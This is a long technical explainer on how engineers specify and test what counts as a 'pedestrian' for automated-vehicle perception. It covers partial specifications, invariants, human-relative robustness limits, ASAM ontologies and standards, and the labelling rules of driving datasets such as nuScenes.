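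A child on her father's shoulders makes little difference to the planner, which must keep clear of him anyway. But she affects the recall score, because a tester who counts two people and finds one box will record 50%. A child in a pram matters more to the planner, because she enters the lane before the person pushing her when they step off the kerb. The 1971 agreement covers the person pushing the pram but doesn't mention the child in it.

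### Mannequins, posters and reflections

A detector that reports a person on a bus-shelter poster has made an error, but the error is harmless if the planner has data showing that the figure is beside the road and not moving. A life-size figure on the back of a bus is more troublesome because it appears in the vehicle's own lane, and the planner may brake hard if the figure is classified as a pedestrian. Lidar can help because it measures a flat surface where a person would have depth.

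Like a real person, a mannequin has depth, and from 40 metres away it may be indistinguishable from someone standing still. If it is in the road, the vehicle should avoid it either way, since hitting a person is worse than braking for a mannequin. A requirement can therefore specify that the perception function report any solid, human-shaped object on the roadway as a person, and set limits on false alarms mainly for flat images and objects away from the road.

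Reflections don't fit this rule. If a shop window reflects a woman standing behind a parked van, the camera appears to see her where no one is standing. The detected position is wrong, but the detection is the only available evidence that someone may be about to step out. A tester who counts it only as a ghost object would push developers to discard that evidence.

Uber's one-second suppression of braking shows the danger of handling false alarms outside perception. At 43 mph, the Tempe vehicle travelled about 19 metres in that second. The perception requirement has to limit false alarms tightly enough that nobody is tempted to add such a delay.

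### Delivery robots and animals

On 27 December 2024, a driverless Waymo taxi and a Serve Robotics sidewalk delivery robot collided in West Hollywood. According to TechCrunch's *A Waymo robotaxi and a Serve delivery robot collided in Los Angeles* (2024), a video shows the robot crossing a street at night. The AI Incident Database's *Waymo Robotaxi Allegedly Collides With Serve Robotics Delivery Bot in Los Angeles* records that the robot reportedly moved into the turning lane. Landes's *Waymo Robotaxi Collides with Delivery Robot in Los Angeles Intersection* reports that the taxi was turning right and braked but still hit the robot at 4 mph, and that Waymo's system had detected an "inanimate object". These accounts don't establish whether that classification delayed the braking.

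"Inanimate object" is a fair description for judging whether a collision would injure anybody in the taxi's path, but not for predicting whether the object will stay where it is. A single class often has to be used for both purposes, even though an object's risk of injury doesn't determine whether it will move. The collapsed man can be hurt but won't move, while an empty delivery robot can't be hurt but may roll into the lane at walking speed. The American definitions of a pedestrian all begin with a person, so none of them covers the robot, even when it uses a pedestrian crosswalk.

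Animals move too, and less predictably. If a dog has crossed the lane and its owner is still on the kerb, the gap between them may look wide enough to drive through, but a lead could be stretched across it. If a small animal is on its own, braking hard to avoid it may put the people in the car behind at greater risk than hitting it would.

The California Highway Patrol (2026) observes in an enforcement manual that the variety of consumer transportation devices grows every year. A requirement therefore has to state what the vehicle should do about a moving object that fits none of its listed classes. The software in Tempe treated such an object as stationary.

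## What can be specified without a complete definition?

Engineers who cannot define "pedestrian" exactly can still state constraints that every correct output must satisfy. For example, snowfall does not change whether someone is a pedestrian, and no pedestrian is as tall as a house. Such a constraint is a partial specification because it does not determine the correct output for every input.

*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) assesses which requirements in the software part of ISO 26262 a learned component could meet. It estimates that without a specification, about half of the standard's recommended methods for testing and for verification (checking a design against its specification) become unusable, even if engineers can understand how the trained model works. The estimates weight each method by how strongly the standard recommends it.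 With a specification, 97% of the testing methods remain usable even if nobody can understand the model, but only 26% of the verification methods do. Neural networks are hard to understand, so a specification helps mainly with testing, and a partial one helps only with the behavior it covers. Salay and Czarnecki therefore propose that the standard call for the strongest partial specification engineers can write, together with requirements on the data.

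### Conditions on inputs and outputs

Unlike a set of labels, a constraint also applies to images nobody has recorded. Salay and Czarnecki treat the perception function as a mathematical function F that assigns an output F(I) to each input I. A constraint on F can take the form of a precondition and a postcondition:

For every input I: if I satisfies the precondition, then the pair (I, F(I)) satisfies the postcondition.

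Suppose the precondition is that the camera works and its lens is clean, and the postcondition is that no reported pedestrian moves faster than 15 m/s. This specification rules out reporting a pedestrian at 30 m/s, but it allows the function to report either three pedestrians or none for the same scene. A partial specification like this one must permit at least one output for each input and may permit many, whereas a complete specification would permit exactly one.

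For a classifier that only answers yes or no, engineers can write two kinds of condition:

- **Sufficient condition:** if I satisfies C, then F(I) = yes.
- **Necessary condition:** if F(I) = yes, then I satisfies C.

Salay and Czarnecki give examples of a sufficient and a necessary condition for being a pedestrian. Under the sufficient condition, an object is a pedestrian if it has two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected, and is in a standing posture. Under the necessary condition, an object that is 8 feet (2.44 m) or taller is not a pedestrian. Neither condition determines how to classify a woman in a wheelchair, a dog or a dustbin, so the detector has to learn this from examples.

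A mannequin meets the sufficient condition. So does a passenger standing in a passing tram, although the two researchers' own definition of a pedestrian excludes such passengers. An engineer could add "alive" and "outside a vehicle" to the condition, but a camera cannot measure whether something is alive, and "outside a vehicle" again requires deciding whether a kick scooter is a vehicle.

The necessary condition is more reliable. The shoulders of a man 1.95 m tall are at about 1.60 m, and a six-year-old sitting on them adds roughly 0.65 m. Their combined height of about 2.25 m is still under the limit. But they exceed it if the child raises her arms, or if the software overestimates their distance by 10%, because the height it calculates from an image is proportional to the distance.

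If a vehicle applied both conditions as fixed rules, it might stop unnecessarily for the mannequin, while it would leave the father and daughter off its list of pedestrians. Raising the limit to 12 feet would keep them on the list, but the condition would then exclude fewer objects that aren't pedestrians.

Salay and Czarnecki say only that their two conditions hold with high likelihood. The formulas omit this qualification. Each is an "if … then" statement about every input, so a single exception makes it false. A tester who finds a violation therefore still has to work out whether the detector or the condition is wrong.

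### Changes that should not matter

Engineers can also specify how the output should respond when the input changes. An invariant is a change g that must leave the output as it was:

F(g(I)) = F(I)

An equivariant pairs a change in the input with a matching change g′ in the output:

F(g(I)) = g′(F(I))

If a street scene is mirrored from left to right, a pedestrian detector should still find the same people, with each box moved to its mirrored position. A traffic sign detector would also need to change some labels, because mirroring turns a left arrow into a right arrow. The invariants Salay and Czarnecki suggest for pedestrians include changes in position, snow, lighting, season and clutter.

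Taken literally, even a simple invariant can require too much. One of their examples requires a detector to give the same answer when an image's content moves one pixel to the right. If black pixels fill the gap on the left, 1,920 such moves turn any image 1,920 pixels wide completely black, so the detector would have to give every such image the same answer as a black one. The puzzle of the heap has the same structure. The engineer can easily fix this by requiring that the whole pedestrian stay in the picture. A limit for snow is harder to set because snow hides a person gradually.

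Some constraints apply only to large numbers of images. For example, the heights of the people in a collection should match those of the population. If hardly anyone is shorter than 1.4 m, children are probably missing, although no single image is wrong. Other constraints concern a pedestrian's surroundings. Salay and Czarnecki suggest requiring that a pedestrian be within a certain distance of the road and not in a shop window. That would exclude many mannequins, but also useful reflections, such as that of the woman behind the parked van.

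### The grounding problem

A program can apply the shop-window rule only if it can recognize shop windows. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem, and they illustrate it by writing their sufficient condition in first-order logic. In words, the formula reads:

I is an object that contains two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, and the legs, arms and torso are connected.

Anyone can check a formula like this for mistakes. It leaves out the standing posture, for example, and it doesn't require the head to be connected to anything. But a program cannot evaluate it on a camera image without first finding the legs. A leg may appear as a trouser leg, a prosthesis or a dark patch below a coat, and nobody has a complete rule for recognizing legs from pixels. The formula replaces one word that engineers can't define from pixels with four others that have the same problem. They could train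 a leg detector on labelled legs, but then the specification would depend on samples again.

Salay and Czarnecki propose using a representation closer to the image, such as a wire-frame figure of the body that a program can try to fit to the pixels. They point to deformable part models, an older method of detecting pedestrians that describes a body as an arrangement of movable parts. Such a model still learns partly from examples, but they count it as a specification because a person can inspect it and understand what it covers. For example, an engineer could notice that a seated figure in a wheelchair doesn't fit the model, which would be hard to discover from a neural network's millions of parameters.

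### Using constraints during development

Constraints are easiest to use when they refer to things a program can measure, such as height or speed. If the lidar shows that an object labelled "pedestrian" is 3 metres tall, a data team can send the label back for review. The team can also use an invariant to create new data. Salay and Czarnecki describe software that adds snow to an existing image, so that the copy can keep the original's label. Barzamini, Rahimi and colleagues (2022) collect attributes that commonly accompany pedestrians, such as a wheelchair, because existing datasets may not represent everyone on the road.

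Altered copies help only with cases similar to those already in the collection, so they do not remove the problem of open texture.

Engineers can also use constraints to choose, train and test a model. Convolutional networks apply the same filters across the whole image, so they suit a requirement that an object's position should not matter. During training, engineers can add a penalty for violating a constraint. If the detector gives a score of 0.9 to an image of a pedestrian and 0.4 to a copy with snow added, the training program can penalize the difference of 0.5 and adjust the parameters to reduce it. In testing, engineers can compare the detector's outputs for the two images without knowing the correct label.

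Once the vehicle is on the road, a separate program called a safety monitor can check the outputs and trigger a safe reaction if something is wrong. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin et al., 2024) reviews research on such monitors. The monitor for a factory robot that must not collide with people can compare the robot's braking distance with the distance to any object a laser detects. A car that stopped for every such object would hardly be usable. If the car must stop for a pedestrian but only slow slightly behind another vehicle, its monitor has to rely on the learned classification it is supposed to check.

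Ferreira and colleagues think monitors based on knowledge of the task are effective, but experts have to design a new one for each application, and these monitors seem to raise more false alarms. They also found that published evaluations of monitoring methods used different procedures and reached conflicting results, so they draw no firm conclusion about which methods work. Other checks set formal conditions on the vehicle's behavior, such as the distance it keeps.

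### Combining programmed rules with a trained detector

Salay and Czarnecki describe several ways to combine programmed rules with a trained model. In a gated architecture, the rules run first, and the trained detector receives only the cases they can't decide. With the two conditions above, the rules would class a mannequin as a pedestrian and the father and daughter with her arms raised as something else, and neither error could be corrected by the detector because it wouldn't receive those cases. They justify this order by saying the partial specification is guaranteed to be reliable wherever it applies, which is a stronger claim than their own "high likelihood". The grounding problem also makes the condition about legs and arms difficult to program.

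A simplex architecture uses the trained detector by default and switches to a cautious programmed rule when the detector has low confidence. In one example, the rule treats any object under 8 feet tall as a pedestrian. If the detector is unsure about a dustbin, the car drives more cautiously than necessary, which is usually acceptable. The rule doesn't help if the detector is confidently wrong, because a high score doesn't trigger it. For instance, the detector might classify a man who has collapsed in the road as debris with a score of 0.95. Ferreira and colleagues warn that neural networks can be wrong with high confidence, so developers can't rely on the raw scores to detect failures. They add that methods with provably accurate estimates of uncertainty were too slow for real-time use.

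A safety envelope runs a programmed component alongside the trained detector. The vehicle relies only on the programmed component for safety, so its safety doesn't depend on the detector's confidence. This works if engineers can replace the original requirement with a stronger one that they can specify completely. Salay and Czarnecki suggest replacing "detect all pedestrians within 10 meters" with "detect obstacles within 10 meters". A component that detects all obstacles also detects all pedestrians, and engineers can program it using lidar or radar measurements. The trained detector can improve the vehicle's behaviour within the limits that the obstacle detector sets.

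With a safety envelope, the vehicle can avoid a mannequin or a child on a scooter without anyone having to decide whether either is a pedestrian. Engineers still have to decide what counts as an obstacle. If they include only objects that rise more than 30 cm above the road, they may exclude a man lying on his back. If they lower the limit to 5 cm, the vehicle may stop for a crumpled cardboard box. But they can measure height and study in advance where the limit will cause mistakes, as they can with an airbag's acceleration threshold.

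The stronger requirement also can't replace every use of the word "pedestrian". An obstacle detector might locate a girl on a kick scooter beside the road without indicating that she could enter the lane. Salay and Czarnecki also mention that if a vehicle can't avoid hitting one of two obstacles, the planner needs information about which one is a person.

### How much frost should a detector tolerate?

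A requirement that snow or frost should not change the answer needs a limit on how much snow or frost it covers. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) derive such a limit from human performance. They argue that if a change to an image does not affect people's decisions, it should not affect the machine's either.

They first needed a scale for the size of a change. The setting of a brightness filter would not do, since the same setting can hide objects in a bright image and reveal them in a dark one. They used visual information fidelity (VIF), a measure that compares an altered image with the original and was designed to match human judgements of quality. It equals 1 if the altered image is as good as the original and falls towards 0 as visual information disappears. The visual change Δv is:

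- Δv = 0 if people cannot see the alteration, or if it improves the image
- Δv = 1 − VIF otherwise

Hu and colleagues then define two requirements, each with its own limit on Δv:

- **Correctness-preservation:** accuracy on altered images with Δv ≤ t_c must be at least as high as accuracy on the originals.
- **Prediction-preservation:** for altered images with Δv ≤ t_p, the model must give the same answer as for the original at least as often as it does for the most slightly altered images.

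One example illustrates the difference between correctness-preservation and prediction-preservation using ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, and six altered versions of three photographs. The model correctly classified one of the three originals and two of the six altered images. Its accuracy was one third on both sets, so it satisfied correctness-preservation. It kept its original answer for all three slightly altered images but for only five of the six overall, so it failed prediction-preservation.

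As the example shows, a model can satisfy correctness-preservation while being wrong most of the time. A model that answered "no car" to every image would satisfy both requirements. Its answers would never change, and its accuracy would stay the same as long as cars were equally common among the original and the altered images. Engineers therefore also have to require a minimum accuracy on the original images.

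### The experiment with human participants

To find the limits, Hu and colleagues showed about 2,000 people images for 200 milliseconds each and asked them to choose between "car" and "not car". The images came from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the researchers altered them in eight ways: colour shift, contrast, defocus blur, brightness, frost, colour jitter, JPEG compression and random noise. For each alteration, they sampled 1,000 pairs of original and altered images and had five people judge every image, which gave 80,000 answers. No participant saw more than one version of the same image.

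The researchers sorted the pairs by visual change (Δv) and looked for the point where human performance dropped significantly. For frost, accuracy held until Δv passed 0.84, and consistency held until it passed 0.91. A model should therefore recognize cars under frost as accurately as without it, up to a visual change of 0.84. For changes in contrast, the limits were much further apart, at 0.77 for accuracy and 0.28 for consistency.

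The limits also depend on the images. In a second experiment with CIFAR-10, a set of small, low-resolution pictures, both limits for frost were 0.61. Hu and colleagues therefore say that developers can reuse a limit for similar images but not for a different kind of image. Viewing time matters too. Participants saw each image for a fifth of a second. A driver who can look at a frosted scene for a full second may recognize more, and a limit based on longer viewing would then be stricter.

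None of the 13 models that the researchers tested satisfied the requirements with 95% confidence. Some failed by a wide margin, such as a CIFAR-10 model whose accuracy fell from 99.4% on the original images to 91.3% on images with altered contrast. Other failures were small and owed as much to the test's statistical uncertainty as to the model. With random noise, ResNet50's accuracy fell from 99.53% to 99.08%, a difference of 0.45 percentage points with a standard deviation of 0.61. Given that much uncertainty, it could have passed only by scoring about 1 point higher on the noisy images than on the originals, which would have required an accuracy above 100%. A more precise test would be needed to tell whether such a model meets the requirement.

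Under JPEG compression, one of the seven CIFAR-10 models ranked second-best for correctness-preservation but worst for prediction-preservation. Its accuracy dropped by about 3 percentage points, but its predictions changed for more than 6% of the images, which accuracy alone would not have shown.

### Labels are still necessary

Checking correctness-preservation requires labels for the test images, but checking prediction-preservation doesn't, because the tester only compares the model's answers with each other. Finding the human limit for accuracy also required labels, which came from ImageNet's existing hierarchy of classes, where someone had already decided which vehicles count as cars.

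The experimenters would have to decide for themselves who counts as a pedestrian. If they showed participants a child on a kick scooter through light frost, the participants might all see her clearly and still disagree about whether to press "pedestrian". Human performance can therefore supply the part of the performance specification that states how much degradation the function must tolerate, but the concept specification still has to define "pedestrian".

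### Comparing models with people over the full range

Members of the same group later extended the method. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, used 14 alterations, 16 classes of object and 7,718 participants. Instead of setting one limit, they plotted accuracy over the whole range of Δv from 0 to 1, for people and for each model. They then calculated how close a model comes to human performance:

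human-relative index = 1 − (area by which the human curve lies above the model's) ÷ (area under the human curve)

An index of 1 means that the model is at least as accurate as people at every level of degradation, and no model reached it. For Gaussian noise, three of the 21 models were at least as consistent as people over the whole range. These three were also more accurate than people once Δv exceeded 0.85, when people could recognize very little. A requirement based on human performance is therefore a minimum that some models can exceed.

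The comparison also showed that four types of noise affected people in much the same way, but the models performed better with some types than with others. A developer who tested only one type could therefore miss a weakness that no human observer would expect.

Training on images from the full range narrowed the gap. After Shen and colleagues retrained a standard ResNet-50 with altered images from a set of about 12,000, its index for frost rose from 0.52 to 0.69. Both studies used models from before 2025, so these figures don't show how current models perform, but developers can apply the same procedure to newer ones.

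The measure of visual change, Δv, works only for alterations to pixels, such as blur, noise and frost. Shen and colleagues say that geometric changes would need a different measure. Δv therefore cannot measure how much a person lying in the road differs from one standing.

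## Do ontologies and standards settle what the words mean?

The word "pedestrian" can cover different people in a requirement, a labelling guideline and a test report. Standards bodies and researchers have tried to prevent this with shared vocabularies. The most elaborate kind is an ontology, which defines classes, their properties and the relations between them in a form that a program can process.

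### What an ontology adds to a list

Suppose a dataset comes with a plain list of classes: pedestrian, wheelchair user, cyclist, car. A program treats these as four unrelated strings. A tester who asks for all the pedestrians won't get the wheelchair users unless she remembers to ask for them too.

A small invented ontology could connect the names like this:

1. A pedestrian is a kind of person, and a person is a kind of road user.
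2. A wheelchair is a kind of mobility aid.
3. A wheelchair user is a person who uses a wheelchair.
4. A person who uses a mobility aid is a pedestrian.
5. Nobody is a pedestrian and a cyclist at the same time.

An annotator records that object 17 is a person, object 18 is a wheelchair, and object 17 uses object 18. A program can infer from statement 3 that object 17 is a wheelchair user, and from statements 2 and 4 that object 17 is a pedestrian, so the tester's search will find this person. If a second annotator has labelled object 17 as a cyclist, statement 5 produces a contradiction, which the program can report. An engineer who later adds "a walking frame is a kind of mobility aid" doesn't have to change anything else.

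Somebody chose statement 4, and an ontology with the opposite statement would be just as consistent. The program also relies on an annotator or detector for the three facts about the image, which is the grounding problem again. If a man walks behind his own empty wheelchair and leans on its handles, somebody has to decide whether he "uses" it. The program can work out what follows from either answer but has no basis for choosing between them.

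Relations are also useful for describing situations. Westhofen, in *Ontologies as a connecting and formal element for developing automated systems*, gives the example of a pedestrian hidden from view while the vehicle passes parked vehicles on a two-lane urban road. A list of classes contains the pedestrian and the parked vehicles, but it can't express that the vehicles hide the pedestrian. If the relation is labelled, a test team can search its recordings for this situation and count how often it occurs. Ontologies are less suited to describing movement, which *Enhancing Scenario-based Testing for Automated Driving Systems* attributes to their symbolic nature.

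### Road users in the ASAM standards

ASAM is an association that publishes technical standards for vehicle development. Its labelling standard, OpenLABEL, specifies a file format for labels and a set of tags for describing scenarios. Version 1.0.0, released in November 2021 (ASAM, 2021), was still current in March 2026.

A second ASAM project, OpenXOntology, was meant to supply the definitions. ASAM started it because its standards each defined the same central concepts, sometimes in contradictory ways. ASAM says it originally planned for OpenXOntology to define what to label and OpenLABEL to define how to label it. But ASAM classes OpenXOntology only as a "concept", a demonstration of how such an ontology could be set up, and OpenLABEL has its own definitions of road users.

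OpenLABEL arranges 243 classes in a tree, which the simulation association ASCS reproduces in *openlabel Properties*. The definitions below also appear in *openlabel Classes*, a listing from the research project GAIA-X 4 PLC-AAD.

| Class | Is a kind of | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Road user | (top of this branch) | "Something which uses a road to travel" |
| Human | Road user | "A person" |
| Pedestrian | Human | "A person who is using a road without the use of a vehicle" |
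| Wheelchair user | Human | "A person who is travelling in a wheelchair" |
| Wheelchair | Vehicle | "A chair fitted with wheels for use as a means of transport" |

The dictionary search for "pedestrian" led from "person" to "human", and OpenLABEL leads from "human" back to "person". More importantly for a test, OpenLABEL makes wheelchair users a separate category from pedestrians rather than a subcategory. Since it also classes a wheelchair as a vehicle, its wording excludes wheelchair users from pedestrians. In the earlier test with 1,000 people, the detector missed only the five in wheelchairs. Under the invented ontology, recall for pedestrians is 995 out of 1,000, or 99.5%. Under OpenLABEL it is 995 out of 995, or 100%, and the five misses show up only if somebody also requests a score for wheelchair users.

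OpenLABEL has no class more specific than "human" for the child on a kick scooter. It defines a vehicle as a mode of transport that can be operated on a road, so she is using a vehicle and isn't a pedestrian. She isn't a cyclist, because a cycle must be pedal-driven, and she isn't a driver, because a driver's vehicle must be motorised. The worker resurfacing a lane doesn't even clearly count as a road user, since he isn't using the road to travel.

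Other ASAM standards classify the same people and things differently. OpenSCENARIO XML, a format for describing simulated test scenarios, listed a wheelchair as a category of pedestrian up to version 1.3. Version 1.4 deprecates that entry, and users should describe a wheelchair as a vehicle instead, according to ASAM's *Enumeration PedestrianCategory*. The format still lists an animal as a category of pedestrian, while OpenLABEL separates animals from humans. Open Simulation Interface is a standard for exchanging simulation data. Its definition in *Traffic participant* includes any movable object that may travel on the road network, which would cover the delivery robot in West Hollywood.

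ASAM began a project in February 2025 to align these definitions. ASAM's *Align definition of traffic participants across OpenX standards* (2025) states that "none of these definitions are aligned" and that companies therefore need their own translations between the standards. Six companies enrolled, including BMW and the software supplier Vector. The change to wheelchairs in OpenSCENARIO is part of this work.

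Agreement of this kind makes data from different companies easier to combine and helps with traceability. If every label, requirement and test refers to a class by its identifier, a company that adopts the new version can find everything the wheelchair change affects. It then has to check what its software does with the new class. For example, if the planner keeps less distance from vehicles than from pedestrians, it might start passing too close to wheelchair users, even though they are as vulnerable as before.

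### Vocabularies for the operational design domain

Standards for describing the ODD have a similar purpose. The British specification PAS 1883, which ASAM lists among its references in the 2020 edition, and the international standard ISO 34503 provide taxonomies, or ordered lists of the conditions that an ODD description should cover. OpenLABEL incorporates the structure of PAS 1883 and refers to its sections for the details. There are three main branches:

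- Scenery includes roads, junctions, buildings and roadworks.
- Environmental conditions include weather, lighting and connectivity.
- Dynamic elements include the other traffic and the speed of the vehicle itself.

A manufacturer can use these terms to state that its vehicle drives on minor roads in daylight and without snowfall, and an assessor can check whether the tests included each condition. In 2024, ISO published a related standard, ISO 34504, to help assessors connect an ODD with categories of test scenario.

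The taxonomy, as reproduced in OpenLABEL, distinguishes three types of rainfall by how the rain forms, but it groups all road users under a single entry, "agent type", with no subdivisions. An ODD description can therefore state that pedestrians will be present, but the definition of a pedestrian must come from elsewhere.

### Deriving a vocabulary from text

The ASAM definitions come from committees. In *A multi-level semantic web*, Barzamini, Shahzad and colleagues (2021) instead tried to derive a partial specification from how people write about pedestrians. They use "semantic web" to mean a network of terms connected by labelled relations.

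The researchers first searched a large collection of digitized books for nouns and verbs that often appear directly next to "pedestrian" or within four words of it. They then took more terms from two online tools that suggest related words. The four searches produced 3,273 terms, and removing duplicates left 1,207.

They then filtered the terms by their similarity to "pedestrian". Two language models, one trained on Wikipedia and the other on Google News, represented each word as a list of numbers based on the words that tend to surround it. The researchers compared each list with the one for "pedestrian" and kept the top quarter of the scores from each model, which left 303 terms. This method finds words that occur in similar contexts, which are not necessarily kinds of pedestrian. For example, the closest word in the Google News model was "bicyclist".

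Grouping the isolated words into topics failed because one group contained "elderly", "intoxicated" and "cobblestone" together. The researchers therefore collected about 1.3 million tweets that mentioned pedestrians along with one of the terms. A program sorted the words in these tweets into 30 groups. The researchers named each group by hand, calling one "disabled person needing help to cross" and another "criminal gangs on street".

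Finally, software split the tweets into subject, verb and object, for instance "bus hit wheelchair". After more filtering, the finished web had 78 entities and 339 relations. The relations mostly describe events that people tweet about, such as "killed", "hit", "filmed" and "closed" between "pedestrian" and "freeway". A developer could notice from the web that wheelchairs belong in the dataset, but "bus hit wheelchair" doesn't establish that the person in the wheelchair is a pedestrian.

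### Adding wheelchairs to the training data

Barzamini and colleagues tested whether the web could improve a detector. They started with YOLOv5, an object detector already trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. "Wheelchair" was prominent in the web but missing from COCO's labels, so they added 608 images of people in wheelchairs from two other datasets, drew one box around each person and wheelchair together, and retrained the detector. They tested it before and after retraining on 106 new wheelchair images and on a sample of COCO images already used to train it.

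| Test images | Recall before | Recall after | Precision before | Precision after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 106 wheelchair images | 0.872 | 0.943 | 0.153 | 0.764 |
| COCO sample | 0.745 | 0.747 | 0.324 | 0.329 |

The detector had already found 87% of the people in wheelchairs, so the increase in recall means it found seven or eight more people, if each image shows one. The increase in precision is much larger, but some of it may come from the labelling convention. The test labels required a single box around person and chair, which the retrained detector had learned to draw, while the original detector had learned from COCO's boxes. The new training and test images also came from the same two sources.

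The researchers repeated the experiment with separate boxes for the person and the wheelchair. Those results are harder to use because the published rows for the wheelchair images and the combined test set appear to be swapped. If so, recall on the wheelchair images rose from 0.935 to 0.957 and precision from 0.162 to 0.485.

Neither version shows that the semantic web was needed to choose the images. The experiment did not compare them with 608 other images of people. Anyone who had noticed that the dictionary definition excludes wheelchair users could also have suggested the same addition.

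Barzamini, Rahimi and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Generalizability of ML-enabled Software through Domain Specification*, tested the idea on a larger scale. They derived simple statements about pedestrians from text and images, found statements with no example in the driving dataset CityPersons, and added 2,797 images containing the missing examples. On a test set of 841 images, a detector's average precision, which summarizes its precision over different levels of recall, rose from 0.57 to 0.71 after retraining. Almost half of the test images came from the same datasets as the added ones, which favoured the retrained detector. The researchers also report that selecting images this way worked better than adding them at random.

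Training data can improve without correct definitions, though. The derived statements include "pedestrian riding motorcycle", which contradicts every definition of a pedestrian considered so far. Images of motorcyclists may still help a detector find people, but a tester who used the statement as a criterion would count motorcyclists as pedestrians.

### Checking what a dataset covers

A vocabulary can also serve as a checklist for existing data. Barzamini, Shahzad and colleagues used a program that describes images in words and compared its output for six datasets with the web's 78 entities. On average, only about 10 entities matched exactly. They then paired words with similar meanings and asked an independent researcher which pairs referred to the same feature. By that measure, each dataset had counterparts for 68% to 71% of the entities.

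An entity may have no counterpart even when the data includes it, because the image program may lack a word for it or the similarity filter may have discarded the right match. For instance, the software paired "wheelchair" from the web with "bike" from the images, and the researcher rejected the pair. Somebody would have to look at the images to find out whether they showed bicycles or wheelchairs misidentified as bikes.

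The later framework in *CADE* (Barzamini and Rahimi, 2022) automates more of this process. It started with 412 terms related to "pedestrian" and retrieved about 52,000 documents about them from encyclopedias and web searches. Software grouped the text into 843 topics and merged similar ones, leaving 452. The researchers then ran an object detector on three driving datasets and searched for the detected objects among the topics. They report that the datasets missed 48% of the pedestrian topics, including the whole branch on walking disabilities.

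That branch is a useful warning to anyone collecting data, but the 48% is hard to interpret because many topics have little to do with people on roads. One branch is labelled "racial protest". Another topic contains "stochastic", "Brownian", "Markov" and "diffusion", which come from the mathematics of random walks. Barzamini and Rahimi interpret it as pedestrians who walk randomly and count it among the topics missing from the datasets. Five doctoral students reviewed a sample of pedestrian topics and judged 72% of the terms relevant on average.

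A person therefore has to review the checklist before anyone uses it to judge a dataset. A coverage check against the reviewed checklist can reveal omissions that an overall recall score would hide. It still can't determine whether the child on the kick scooter counts as a pedestrian, because a dataset may contain hundreds of such children with inconsistent labels.

### Replacing the word with a dummy

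Braking tests avoid defining "pedestrian" by specifying a dummy that counts as one. Under UN Regulation 152, the US safety standard FMVSS 127 and the consumer programme Euro NCAP, testers drive a car towards the dummy to check whether the car brakes automatically. The dummy's size, shape and appearance to the car's sensors are specified in advance.

Two laboratories can therefore repeat the test and compare their results. They also measure whether the car hits the dummy and how fast it is going if it does. These measures are closer to the safety goal than the overlap of two boxes. The result depends on the whole chain from the sensors to the brakes, so a detector that finds the dummy too late will fail even if it classifies the dummy correctly.

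A dummy specified this precisely is unlike most real pedestrians. A car that brakes for an upright adult figure may still miss a woman in a wheelchair or a man who has collapsed in the road. A developer could also tune a detector to the dummy and pass the test without improving how well it detects people.

An annotator who follows the word "person" would leave a dummy unlabelled, so a detector that reported it would score a false positive. On the test track, however, the car must detect the dummy to pass. Each test is consistent with its own specification, so a developer whose car must pass both needs to record which specification applies to which data.

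Test organizations can add more dummies, and Euro NCAP also uses a cyclist and a motorcyclist. Each addition makes the required response clear for one more kind of road user. However, somebody has to think of that road user first, and no organization will have a dummy for a new kind, such as a person wearing powered boots, before that kind exists.

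## What do the labelling guidelines of driving datasets require?

A pedestrian detector learns from recordings of real streets, and somebody has to decide which people in them are pedestrians. Companies write these decisions into a labelling guideline. *Annotation Instructions*, by the annotation tool company Kognic, describes such a guideline as "a specification of what you want to be annotated". In its example, annotators draw a box around each car but leave out the side mirrors.

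If a labelling guideline excludes mirrors from a vehicle's box, training penalizes boxes that include them, and tests against the same labels score the narrower boxes as more accurate. If each mirror sticks out 20 cm, the finished detector reports every vehicle as 40 cm too narrow, and a planner that doesn't add this width back could drive too close to a parked van. The guideline therefore sets a requirement for the perception function, even if the safety documents contain nothing about mirrors.

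### Labels and scores in nuScenes

nuScenes is a collection of recordings from streets in the United States and Singapore. Fong, Liong and colleagues (2025), in *nuScenes Revisited*, call it one of the most widely used datasets for automated driving. Its annotator guideline is public, which is unusual. Ma, Hua and Kong (2025), in *AutoExpert*, looked at established lidar datasets and found that only nuScenes and another collection, PandaSet, had released their official annotation guidelines.

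The nuScenes guideline sometimes departs from ordinary usage. The box for a bicycle includes any rider, and annotators don't label the bicycles in a rack individually.

In *nuScenes*, Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2020) had annotators sort objects into 23 classes, then reduced these to 10 for the detection benchmark by merging similar classes and removing those with fewer than 10,000 annotations. Adults, children, construction workers and police officers all became "pedestrian". Wheelchairs, strollers and personal mobility devices, such as kick scooters, became "void" and don't count towards the score.

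The labels therefore distinguish construction workers from other pedestrians, but the scoring treats them all as one class. A detector can classify every police officer as an ordinary pedestrian without lowering its score, although a planner needs to tell them apart at a junction.

Wheelchair users fare worse, because a detector gets no credit for finding them and no penalty for missing them. If it reports a wheelchair user as a pedestrian, the box has no labelled pedestrian to match and counts as a false positive unless the scoring software makes an exception. As under OpenLABEL, recall for pedestrians can therefore be 100% even if a detector misses every wheelchair user, but this benchmark has no separate wheelchair score that would reveal the problem.

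The 10,000 limit is a sensible way to avoid unreliable scores, but it does not take danger into account. The team could have merged wheelchair users into "pedestrian", as it did with police officers. A data card titled *NuScenes Dataset* lists 503 boxes for wheelchairs, 395 for personal mobility devices and 1,072 for strollers. Many of these boxes show the same person in successive frames, so the dataset is unlikely to contain the 299 independent encounters needed to show 99% recall for wheelchair users.

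### Comparing the class lists

Other datasets classify people differently. py123d's *Waymo Open Dataset*, the documentation of a data-conversion library, lists four named classes for Waymo's boxes: vehicle, pedestrian, cyclist and sign. Voxel51's *Step 4*, a labelling tutorial, lists eight classes for KITTI, including a separate one for seated people. Ma and colleagues list 25 classes for PandaSet.

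A dash in the table means that the dataset has no separate class for the case. The annotator then needs a written rule that assigns the person to another class or excludes them.

| | nuScenes labels | nuScenes detection score | Waymo boxes | KITTI | PandaSet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist | Bicycle, including the rider | Bicycle | Cyclist | Cyclist | Bicycle |
| Wheelchair user | Wheelchair | Not scored | – | – | – |
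| Kick scooter rider | Personal mobility | Not scored | – | – | Personal mobility device |
| Person pushing a bicycle | – | – | – | – | Perhaps "pedestrian with object" |
| Seated person | Person, with the attribute "sitting" | Pedestrian | – | Person sitting | – |
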